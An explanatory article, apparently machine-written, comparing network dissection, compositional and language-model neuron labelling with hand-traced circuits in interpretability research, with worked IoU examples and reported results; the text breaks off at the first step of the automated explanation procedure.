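# Network dissection and automated neuron labelling compared with hand-traced circuits

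## What is a unit, what is a label and what is a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it, as well as its inputs and outputs. One of its two main methods is to label the network's parts one at a time with a word, a logical formula or a sentence that says what each part responds to or does. The other is to pick one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and trace its circuit, the subset of parts and connections that produces it. Both methods require researchers to decide first what counts as a part, which has turned out to be harder than it looked.

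### Layers, activations and units

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and puts each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as input. A neuron is one coordinate in a layer's list of activations. A training algorithm sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples to reduce the network's errors. Because the weights aren't chosen by hand, nobody knows in advance what a given activation stands for.

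In a convolutional network, which is designed for images, the same small patch of weights slides across the whole picture and produces a map, called a channel, with one activation per position. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. They counted a channel as firing wherever its activation was in the top 1% of that channel's activations.

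Language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) then work on each position separately. In the standard form, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field, an MLP block turns its input x into

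W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ expands x into a much longer list, σ is the non-linear function and W₂ shrinks the list back. The neurons of a transformer are the coordinates of that long middle list, σ(W₁x + b₁). GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 of them.

A unit is any part of a network that has a single activation value per input position. Neurons, channels and the learned features described below are all units.

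### Why neurons tempt and why they disappoint

The architecture fixes the neurons, so two laboratories that download the same model find the same ones and can number them and work through the list. Neurons also have a mathematical attraction, because the nonlinearity σ acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinate axes matter to the computation. Researchers therefore call these axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such axes, because one could rotate it and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the network's behaviour.

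Experiments are also easy because researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and feed the network any input. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, by the AI company Anthropic, lists these advantages but reports that single neurons have no consistent relation to what the network does.

Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They found no subtle feature common to all three. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemanticity makes neurons hard to label and connections even harder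 to trace. If one neuron feeds another and each has five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations.

Conversely, one concept may be spread over many neurons. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars quite cleanly, but Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer the car signal is spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition. A layer with n neurons has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many at nearly right angles, so a network can give each concept its own mixture of neurons and store more concepts than it has neurons. The mixtures interfere slightly, but this does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks, which formed both clean and polysemantic neurons, but left open how much of this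 carries over to real networks.

Training can produce a neuron that responds to several kinds of input even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a calculation for a single on/off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly and guesses among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on both.

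### Learned features

One response is to stop taking units from the architecture and learn better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations,

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ),

and its decoder rebuilds x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a fixed direction. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ. The penalty drives most of them to zero, so that a few features have to account for any one activation vector. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and examined 4,096 features from one run in detail. Most looked far more like single concepts than the neurons did. (Some authors, Olah and colleagues among them, also call neurons "features".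 The narrower sense, a unit that a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool has learned, avoids confusion.)

An autoencoder describes what a layer contains and leaves open how the MLP block computed it. A transcoder has almost the same design with a different target: it takes the MLP block's input and has to predict the block's output, so it can stand in for the block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show why this suits circuit tracing. At a given token, the direct contribution of feature i in an early layer to feature j in a later one is

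zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ),

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ the direction it writes to the residual stream and eⱼ the direction that feature j reads. Only zᵢ changes with the input. The rest is a constant that one can compute from the weights and that holds for every input. The features seem no harder to understand, either. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, the raters found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

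Unlike neurons, learned units come from a separate training run, and another run gives different units. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features stay the same when only the random seed changes. A label on such a feature therefore describes part of one of several possible decompositions.

The case against using neurons as units has weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and recovered nearly all of the behaviour with only about 200 neurons, about as few units as with autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP block instead of the neurons in its middle, which alone makes circuits roughly a hundred times larger. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder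 features are effectively single neurons. Across 13 published transcoders, such features make up around half of the feature activity in late layers. They also found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, while its weaker ones mix several concepts. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic therefore depends partly on whether one looks beyond its strongest activations.

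### Firing, using and passing on

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cars, boats and horses. A researcher collects the fifty photographs on which one unit, a channel in a middle layer, fires most strongly, sees wheels in all of them and labels the unit "wheel". That label can mean that the unit fires when a wheel is present, that the network uses the unit to represent wheels, or that the unit passes information about wheels to other units as a step in an algorithm. Writers easily confuse these claims, and each needs its own evidence.

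Observation is enough to show that the unit *fires* on wheels. The researcher needs new photographs of wheels and of other round objects, such as plates, clock faces and portholes. If the channel fires on 90 of 100 wheels and on 3 of 100 plates, the label "wheel" fits. If it fires on 70 of the plates, "round object" was the better label, which the researcher could not have learned from the original fifty photographs. In VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found a channel that fires on airplanes, although nobody had labelled airplanes in the training data. A simple threshold on the channel's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in a different set of images with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

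None of this shows that the network *uses* the unit. The car classifier might rely on the shadow under the vehicle, while the wheel channel responds reliably to wheels but barely affects the output. Testing for use requires changing the unit's activation and measuring the effect. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. Zero is simpler, but it can put the network in a state that no normal input produces. Steering multiplies the activation or sets it to a chosen value, to test whether the output shifts as the label implies. If the network uses the wheel channel to recognise cars, ablating it should lower accuracy on cars but not on horses. Accuracy should also fall more for cars seen from the side than for cars seen from above, whose wheels are hidden. If it falls equally for both, the channel matters for cars, but probably not because of wheels. Increasing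 the channel's activation on a photograph of a boat should raise the score for "car".

The measured effect of an ablation depends heavily on whether one looks at overall accuracy or at accuracy on single classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit whose removal lowered a scene classifier's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, though the damage was uneven across classes. Bau and colleagues measured accuracy on single classes. For "ski resort", the four channels whose removal did the most damage were ones they had labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing those 4 of 512 channels cut accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all classes hardly changed.

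The philosopher Timo Freiesleben doubts that such results show much. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), he says that part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present *and* removing it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He argues that single units mostly fail this test. In one network up to 37 units match "airplane", and he expects that removing all 37 would do little harm. The ski-resort figures are evidence against the general idea that small groups of units hardly matter, but they do not refute him, because Bau and colleagues chose the 20 channels by the damage their removal caused and looked at the labels only afterwards. Testing his prediction would require removing every unit with a given label.

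In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) find the same ambiguity across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and add a case in between. Information may be present in a form that later stages cannot easily read, such as an object's identity in the signals leaving the retina. Information may also be relevant and readable but unused.

To show that the unit *passes on* "wheel", the researcher has to say where the signal goes and what happens to it there. Ablation alone is not enough, because removing the wheel channel would hurt car recognition whether the channel feeds a car detector in the next layer, which combines it with windows and bodywork, or adds directly to the final score for "car". The researcher needs evidence about connections, such as strong positive weights from the wheel channel to the car detector, and a sharp drop in the detector's activation when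 the researcher cuts only that connection. InceptionV1 contains something close to this arrangement. Olah and colleagues found that its car neuron responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. An account this specific leads to predictions that could easily fail, for instance that an upside-down car should excite the neuron much less.

In their most demanding test, on neurons that detect curves, they set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. Researchers can run similar tests on language models by steering. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama names the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small groups of neurons that carry the intermediate step from city to state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

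A circuit is a claim about how parts of a network pass information to one another. Its nodes may be coarse (whole attention heads or MLP blocks) or fine (neurons or features), and the circuit may describe a behaviour over a whole dataset or on one prompt.

### Three approaches and three grounds of comparison

Network dissection uses images in which people, or a model standing in for them, have marked where each concept on a fixed list occurs. It compares the marked regions with the regions where a unit fires, and labels the unit with the concept that overlaps most. Automated neuron labelling shows a language model the text on which a unit fires, asks it for a description, and usually grades the description by how well a model can predict the unit's activations from it. In hand-traced circuit analysis, a researcher follows one behaviour backwards through the network, ablates parts along the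 way and checks how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit remains. Dissection and automated labelling start from evidence about when a unit fires, and researchers must add ablation or steering to learn how the rest of the network uses the unit's output, which is where circuit analysis starts.

One ground of comparison is coverage, or how much of a network an approach explains. Automated labelling has described every neuron in GPT-2 XL, whereas the circuits that Olah and colleagues studied often had fewer than a dozen nodes. Another is false interpretability, in which an explanation looks convincing or scores well but is wrong. A label may fit a neuron's strongest activations and miss the rest, and a circuit may include one real pathway and omit others that do the same work. The last is scaling. Labelling a large number of units takes a lot of work, but it is easy to divide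 among machines. The work of tracing circuits grows with the number and complexity of the behaviours being studied. According to Barez and colleagues, most circuit methods still explain how a model produces a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to trace.

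## How are units scored against annotated concepts?

Network dissection labels a unit with the annotated concept that best overlaps the regions where the unit fires. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and later researchers have mostly built on it by changing one step at a time.

### From annotated images to a label

The images come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled" dataset that Bau and colleagues put together from several existing collections. Its 1,197 concepts fall into six categories: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the annotations are pixel-precise outlines, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and a program gave each pixel one of eleven colour names. The team merged synonyms, ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", left out 29 overly general words such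 as "machine", and dropped any concept with fewer than ten images. Several labels can apply to the same pixel, so a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The average number of example images per concept varies widely by category, from 38 for a scene to 140 for a texture and 59,250 for a colour.

For one unit, here a channel in a convolutional network, the procedure has four steps.

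1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position. Find the threshold T that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotated image. The map is usually much coarser than the image, so bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest known values.
3. Mark every pixel at which the enlarged map reaches T. These are the pixels on which the unit fires.
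4. For every concept, compute the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels where the unit fires and the concept occurs) / (pixels where the unit fires, the concept occurs, or both)

The program adds up the intersection and union counts over the whole dataset, then divides the first total by the second to get the intersection over union (IoU). The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label, and if that IoU exceeds 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector for the concept. To compare layers or networks, they count unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts with at least one detector in a layer.

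T is set separately for each unit so that every unit fires on the same small share of positions, even if it responds to nothing in particular. The sums for a concept include only images that have some label of the same category. Otherwise, a cat unit would score lower for firing on cats in a texture photograph where nobody had outlined any objects. The cut-off of 0.04 is a convention, and other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

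### A worked example

Suppose the dataset has 100,000 pixels and the unit fires on 500 of them. "River" covers 400 pixels, including 100 where the unit fires. Together they cover 500 + 400 − 100 = 800 pixels, so the IoU is 100/800 = 0.125. "Water" covers 1,000 pixels, including 200 where the unit fires, which gives 200/1,300 = 0.154. If these are the two highest-scoring concepts, network dissection labels the unit "water".

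A logical formula can match a unit's active region better than a single concept can. If no pixel is labelled both water and river, "water OR river" covers 1,400 pixels, 300 of which overlap the active region. If adding "AND NOT blue" then removes 500 pixels, only 20 of them from the overlap, the formula covers 900 pixels, 280 of which overlap the region.

| Label | Pixels covered | Overlap | IoU | Precision | Recall |
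|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 400 | 100 | 100/800 = 0.125 | 25% | 20% |
| water | 1,000 | 200 | 200/1,300 = 0.154 | 20% | 40% |
| water OR river | 1,400 | 300 | 300/1,600 = 0.19 | 21% | 60% |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 900 | 280 | 280/1,120 = 0.25 | 31% | 56% |

Precision is the share of the label's pixels on which the unit fires. Recall is the share of the unit's firing pixels that the label covers. IoU is low if either is low. Joining concepts with OR usually raises recall, while AND NOT raises precision and slightly lowers recall.

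A concept's size alone can limit its score. This unit fires on 500 pixels, so its IoU with a concept that covers 10,000 pixels cannot exceed 500/10,000, or 0.05, even if the concept contains all 500. If sky fills a tenth of the dataset, a unit that fires only on sky therefore barely counts as a sky detector. Concepts that cover more than 12,500 pixels or fewer than 20 cannot reach 0.04. So a low IoU may mean that the unit and the concept are unrelated, or that the unit responds to a small part of something large.

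The 0.5% threshold partly determines what kind of label a unit can get. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied it in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original study. With a tighter threshold the method missed some objects, and with a looser one more units got general labels such as colours and large regions. For example, one unit responds to horses and another to paintings, but at a loose enough threshold the best label for both was "brown". They kept the tight 0.5% threshold because it brings out such differences, which is reasonable, but the resulting labels describe only a unit's strongest responses.

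### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues had human raters judge the labels for units in a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into scenes. AlexNet is an image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5). In an earlier study, people had written short descriptions of each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, first checked these descriptions, and a unit counted as interpretable if its description passed. For each interpretable unit, raters then saw a phrase and fifteen images with the most activating patches highlighted, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. They didn't know whether the phrase came from a person or from network dissection.

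| Layer | Interpretable units | Human label judged descriptive | Network dissection label judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels do worst in the first layer, where units respond mainly to colours and simple textures. Broden has only 11 colours and 47 textures, too few to describe most of these units. Even in conv5, how well the labels do depends on the type of concept. Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 86% of the labels on scene units and 75% on object units, but only 39% on texture units.

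The comparison favours the human labels somewhat, because it included a unit only if raters had already approved a human description of it. It is also lenient on both kinds of label, because raters saw only the fifteen images that activated the unit most and did not judge its weaker responses. Some disagreements would need new images to settle. For example, people described one conv4 unit as detecting windows, while the program chose "chequered". Both labels fit the images, and a photograph of a chessboard would help to decide between them.

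### Is a channel better than a random direction?

Labelling single channels makes sense only if they are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of channels. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that a privileged basis encourages features to align with the coordinate axes but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the images that most excited single units with those that most excited random mixtures of units, and found the mixtures about as easy to interpret. Handwritten digits that excited a random mixture also had something in common, such as a loop at the lower left.

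Bau and colleagues used IoU to test this claim. They multiplied the activations of the 256 channels in conv5 by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by Qᵀ undoes it. If the original network computes g(f(x)), where f is everything up to conv5 and g is the rest, then g(QᵀQf(x)) gives the same output. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and smaller rotations produced smaller drops. If most directions were interpretable, the number should have stayed about the same.

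Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one for scenes and one for objects, and the number fell in both. To check that a network can learn from rotated activations, they froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

The experiment is good evidence that channels in these networks line up with human concepts better than random directions do. The rotated units were scored against the same 1,197 concepts and mostly failed to match, so the large number of concepts does not by itself explain the original units' matches. The rotated network is also exactly as accurate as the original, which shows that a network's accuracy does not determine how interpretable its units are.

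The random rotation experiment does not show that the channels are the best directions to label. A random mixture of 256 channels is a weak comparison because it blends whatever all of them respond to. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) instead searched for a rotation in which each pixel's activations would switch on as few units as possible. It extracted interpretable axes from several image classifiers without concept labels. The experiment also does not show that a network needs its particular axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also tested whether later layers can learn to undo a random rotation, and concluded that the choice of axes matters but that no single choice is necessary for the same accuracy.

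Training details also affect how well channels line up with concepts. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but left it with significantly fewer interpretable units. Bau and colleagues suspect that rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training, but they did not test this.

Language models seem to lie in between. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a similar test on the hidden states of 12 models from six families. They recorded each model's activations on 627 sentences, matched every unit in one model with its best-correlated unit in another, and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. A random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, a small drop that appeared in every pair of models.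 When they matched units with human brain responses to the same sentences, rotation lowered the correlation by 17% in one experiment and 27% in the other. In both comparisons, the original axes still gave much lower correlations than the best rotation they could find. These figures can't be compared directly with the 80% drop in AlexNet, because correlation is a graded measure, while a unit either passes the cut-off of 0.04 or fails it. But they suggest that a language model's individual coordinates carry some meaning of their own, and that a label on one of them may miss a cleaner direction nearby.

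### From single concepts to formulas

A single word is often too crude a label, so Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, labelled units with logical formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They kept the same firing threshold and IoU formula, and studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another scene classifier.

About 1,200 concepts and three operators (OR, AND, AND NOT) give around 15 billion possible formulas of up to three concepts, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step. The search first scores every single concept, exactly as in network dissection, and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then extends each of the ten with every other concept and every operator, scores the results and again keeps the best ten. It repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum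 number of concepts. The average IoU of the best formula rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and further concepts added little.

Network dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best formula of length 3 is "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court", with an IoU of 0.12. The formula of length 10 adds a batter's box, a baseball stadium, a baseball field and tennis and badminton courts, excludes football fields and railings, and reaches 0.17. This longer formula shows that the unit detects sports fields in general, for which the dataset had no single word. Another unit's formula is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

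Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their length-10 formulas by hand. They judged 69% meaningful and 31% polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words clearly belong together, such as kinds of tower or things found in bathrooms. Ten responded to a specialised version of a concept, as the water unit does. The other 28 had formulas whose words seem unrelated until one sees the images. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that responds to vertical rails, which nobody had annotated. This classification depends on the inspector spotting what the items share, so some of the 31% may have a common element that Mu and Andreas missed.

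A unit can also look more specialised than it is, because the formulas cover only the top 0.5% of its activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) split each unit's activations into five ranges by strength and found a formula for each. One unit's formulas included "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different ranges. Across all five ranges, they judged about 85% of 128 units polysemantic, though they warn that such judgements are subjective.

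Formulas still require annotated images, but a segmentation model, which outlines objects in pictures, can now annotate them. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, gave such a model a written list of concepts and computed formulas from its outlines. For the strongest range of activations, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human annotations. For the weakest range, it was 0.212 with the model's outlines and 0.219 with human annotations. A user can add a missing concept by typing its name, as long as the segmentation model recognises it.

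### Accuracy and the copy-paste test

To test whether units with better formulas are more useful to the network, Mu and Andreas compared each unit's IoU with the classifier's accuracy on the inputs where that unit fires. In the scene classifier, the correlation was 0.31.

They then did the same for a network that performs natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Here an input is a pair of sentences instead of a pixel. The concepts are words and parts of speech in either sentence, plus the share of words they have in common, and a unit fires whenever its activation is above zero. The correlation was −0.60, so the network was *less* accurate where well-explained units fired. One of these units fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody", and others fire on "sitting" or "sleeping", words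 that are associated with contradiction in the training data but don't establish it.

The opposite signs make sense given the concepts used. Objects and their parts are real evidence about a scene, but single words are poor evidence about whether one sentence implies another, so a unit well described by a short formula over words is probably following a shortcut. A high IoU thus shows that a unit can be described simply with the chosen concepts, which may be good or bad for the task.

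Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict mistakes. In both networks, the units they studied feed almost directly into the final decision, so they could tell from the connection weights which answers each unit makes more likely. They picked units whose formula contained a shortcut or an odd mixture of concepts, then edited an input by hand to raise or lower the units' activation. One unit that makes the answer "clean room" more likely also responds to igloos, and when they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the answer changed to "clean room". The unit for water that isn't blue makes "swimming hole" more likely, and when they coloured the water blue, the answer changed to "grotto". In the language network, they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", and the answer changed from implication to contradiction, although neither is correct for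 the new sentence.

These predictions could have failed, which makes them better evidence than another IoU score. But they are selected examples, and editing the input changes many units at once. The blue-water edit also worked on several other networks that Mu and Andreas had not examined, which suggests that many networks learn the same bias from the training photographs. The igloo edit worked only on the original network. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

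### Do longer formulas explain more or merely fit more?

Raising the maximum formula length can't lower the best IoU, because the search can always keep the shorter formula. The rise from 0.059 to 0.099 is therefore weak evidence by itself that the longer formulas are better explanations. At length 3, 97% of the distinct formulas each describe only one unit, compared with 42% of the labels at length 1. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that units are specialised, but with billions of formulas available, two units would seldom share one anyway.

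*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) scored the labels by detection accuracy, which the search had not maximised. This measure is a form of precision that counts images instead of pixels. It is the share of images containing the label in which the unit fires somewhere on the labelled region. Formulas of length 3 scored higher than single concepts by IoU for 99.8% of ResNet-18's units. By detection accuracy, the single concept was better for 56% of units and the formula for 43%. In AlexNet, the formula was better by detection accuracy for 61% of units. Detection accuracy generally fell as the maximum formula length grew to 10.

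Precision has the opposite bias, so that doesn't settle the matter in favour of short labels. A unit that fires on all sports fields may fire very reliably on bullrings, and "bullring" would then score very well despite describing only a fraction of what the unit does. When Makinwa and colleagues used detection accuracy to choose among the candidates in the beam, 438 of the 512 units got single-concept labels, and the scores tracked the classifier's accuracy less well than before.

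La Rosa and colleagues report precision and recall in pixels, and their averages for ResNet-18 are low. Going from single concepts to formulas of length 3 raised IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but recall rose only from 0.14 to 0.15 and precision from 0.15 to 0.18. A single-concept label with the average precision and recall, 0.15 and 0.14, would already have an IoU of 0.08, so much of the gain probably comes from replacing labels that are too broad or too narrow with more balanced ones. About 85% of the area where a typical unit fires still lies outside its formula. La Rosa and colleagues also hid everything in each image except the region the label describes, and compared the unit's activations before and after. The similarity was 0.62 for single concepts and 0.57 for formulas, so by this measure the formulas were, if anything, slightly worse.

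They also ran the search on untrained networks, and it still returned formulas, mostly unions of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". In a trained ResNet-18, 93% of the formulas for the weakest range of activations were of this kind, compared with none for the strongest range. The formulas for strong activations therefore describe something the units learned in training, even if they describe it incompletely.

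Another worry is overfitting, where a formula matches accidents of the particular images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a limit on how large this effect can be. With probability 1 − δ, the measured IoU of every candidate label lies within

√( ln(2K/δ) / 2n )

of its true value, where K is the number of candidate labels and n is the number of inputs on which the unit fires or the label applies. Take n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. For 1,200 single concepts the limit is 0.023. For the 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts it is 0.037, and for all formulas of up to ten it is about 0.065, which is more than the whole gain of 0.04 that Mu and Andreas found. This is a worst case, and the real error is probably much smaller. On the other hand, the derivation assumes independent inputs, and neighbouring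 pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so n should be much smaller than the number of pixels. A direct check would be to search for formulas on half of the images and score them on the other half.

The first few concepts in a formula often explain more, while later ones increasingly just improve the fit. An informal test is whether a reader can restate the formula as one idea that predicts new cases. Unit 106's formula can be restated as "sports field", which implies that the unit should also fire on a basketball court, even though that concept is not in the formula. The formula's final clause, "AND NOT railing", doesn't suggest any similar prediction.

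### How good is beam search?

Beam search can miss the best formula. A concept that scores badly by itself may score well in combination with another, but the search drops it in the first step if ten others score higher, and never reconsiders it. For years nobody knew how often this happened, because checking every formula wasn't feasible.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, present an algorithm that finds the best formula without scoring every candidate. For any partial formula, it computes the highest and lowest IoU that adding more concepts could produce. If the highest value for one partial formula is below the lowest value for another, the algorithm can safely discard the first and every formula built from it. The estimates are tight because only pixels with several concepts create uncertainty. Many pixels carry just one concept,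 and for those the effect of each operator is known exactly: OR adds the new concept's pixels, AND removes all the single-concept pixels, and AND NOT changes nothing.

On Broden, with formulas of up to three concepts, a beam search that kept five candidates missed the optimal formula for 9% of the units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The loss in IoU was small, though. For the affected units, the optimal formulas raised the average IoU from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. Many of the affected units in DenseNet-161 were therefore close to the 0.04 cut-off, where it is doubtful that any label fits.

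The formulas changed more than the scores. In at least about three quarters of the affected units, the optimal formula contained different concepts, often joined by AND or AND NOT. In others, only the structure changed. For one unit, beam search had found "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The optimum was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040, which applies the colour condition only to tables.

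Guaranteeing the best score makes the algorithm slow. On Broden it takes about 96 minutes per ResNet-18 unit, roughly as long as the original beam search, whereas a beam search that uses similar estimates takes about two minutes. It takes even longer for units that match no concept well, and the time grows exponentially with formula length. The algorithm guarantees only the highest IoU on the given images, so it does not prevent overfitting.

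Two formulas can have the same IoU but different meanings. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. Nothing supports this, because the dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which doesn't imply this. The two formulas have the same IoU because they cover the same pixels in the dataset, and only a photograph of a ball pit in a dining room could show which one describes the unit.

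## How do language models describe neurons?

Network dissection and compositional explanations can describe neurons using only the concepts on their lists. A person looking at the images for Mu and Andreas's unit that responds to vertical rails would simply write "vertical rails". Since 2022, researchers have built systems that write such descriptions, first for image models and then for language models.

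### From a concept list to free text

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, which works like an image captioner for units. It takes the 15 images that excite a unit most and marks the regions where the unit's activation is in its top 1%. One model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who saw these regions, E, would describe them with the words d. Another estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. MILAN then looks for the description with the highest value of

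log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

where λ is 0.2. The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that fit almost anything. Suppose a unit fires on grass near animals, and people would call its regions "grass" 4% of the time and "grass near animals" 2% of the time. An ordinary captioner would answer "grass". But if people use "grass" for 1% of all units and "grass near animals" for only 0.01%, the two values are −2.30 and −2.07, and MILAN chooses the longer description.

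To train these models, Hernandez and colleagues collected three human descriptions for each of about 20,000 units in seven vision models. They then compared MILAN's output with human descriptions on networks left out of the training data, using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. On an AlexNet trained to recognise objects, MILAN scored 0.38, network dissection 0.24 and compositional explanations 0.01. BERTScore is higher for text that resembles a person's sentence, and compositional explanations are formulas built from ORs and NOTs, so their low score doesn't show that they are wrong. MILAN also made plain mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes and missing the cupcakes in a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that MILAN needs a purpose-built set of human descriptions, which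 limits its use on other tasks.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) labels units without human descriptions by using CLIP, a model that gives pictures and matching captions similar lists of numbers. The method runs unlabelled images through the network and records the unit's average activation on each. Separately, CLIP computes how well each image matches each word on a long list. The label is the word whose pattern of matches across the images best fits the unit's pattern of activations. The method can only choose words from the list, but the list is a text file that anyone can extend without outlining objects in images. Because CLIP scores whole images, the method ignores where in the picture the unit fires.

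### Explain, simulate, score

By 2023, general-purpose language models could write descriptions of neurons from a few examples. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI applied this to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They called GPT-2 XL the subject model. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as both the explainer, which writes a description, and the simulator, which tests it. The procedure has four steps.

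1. Run a large set of text excerpts through the subject model, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the excerpts with the highest activations.
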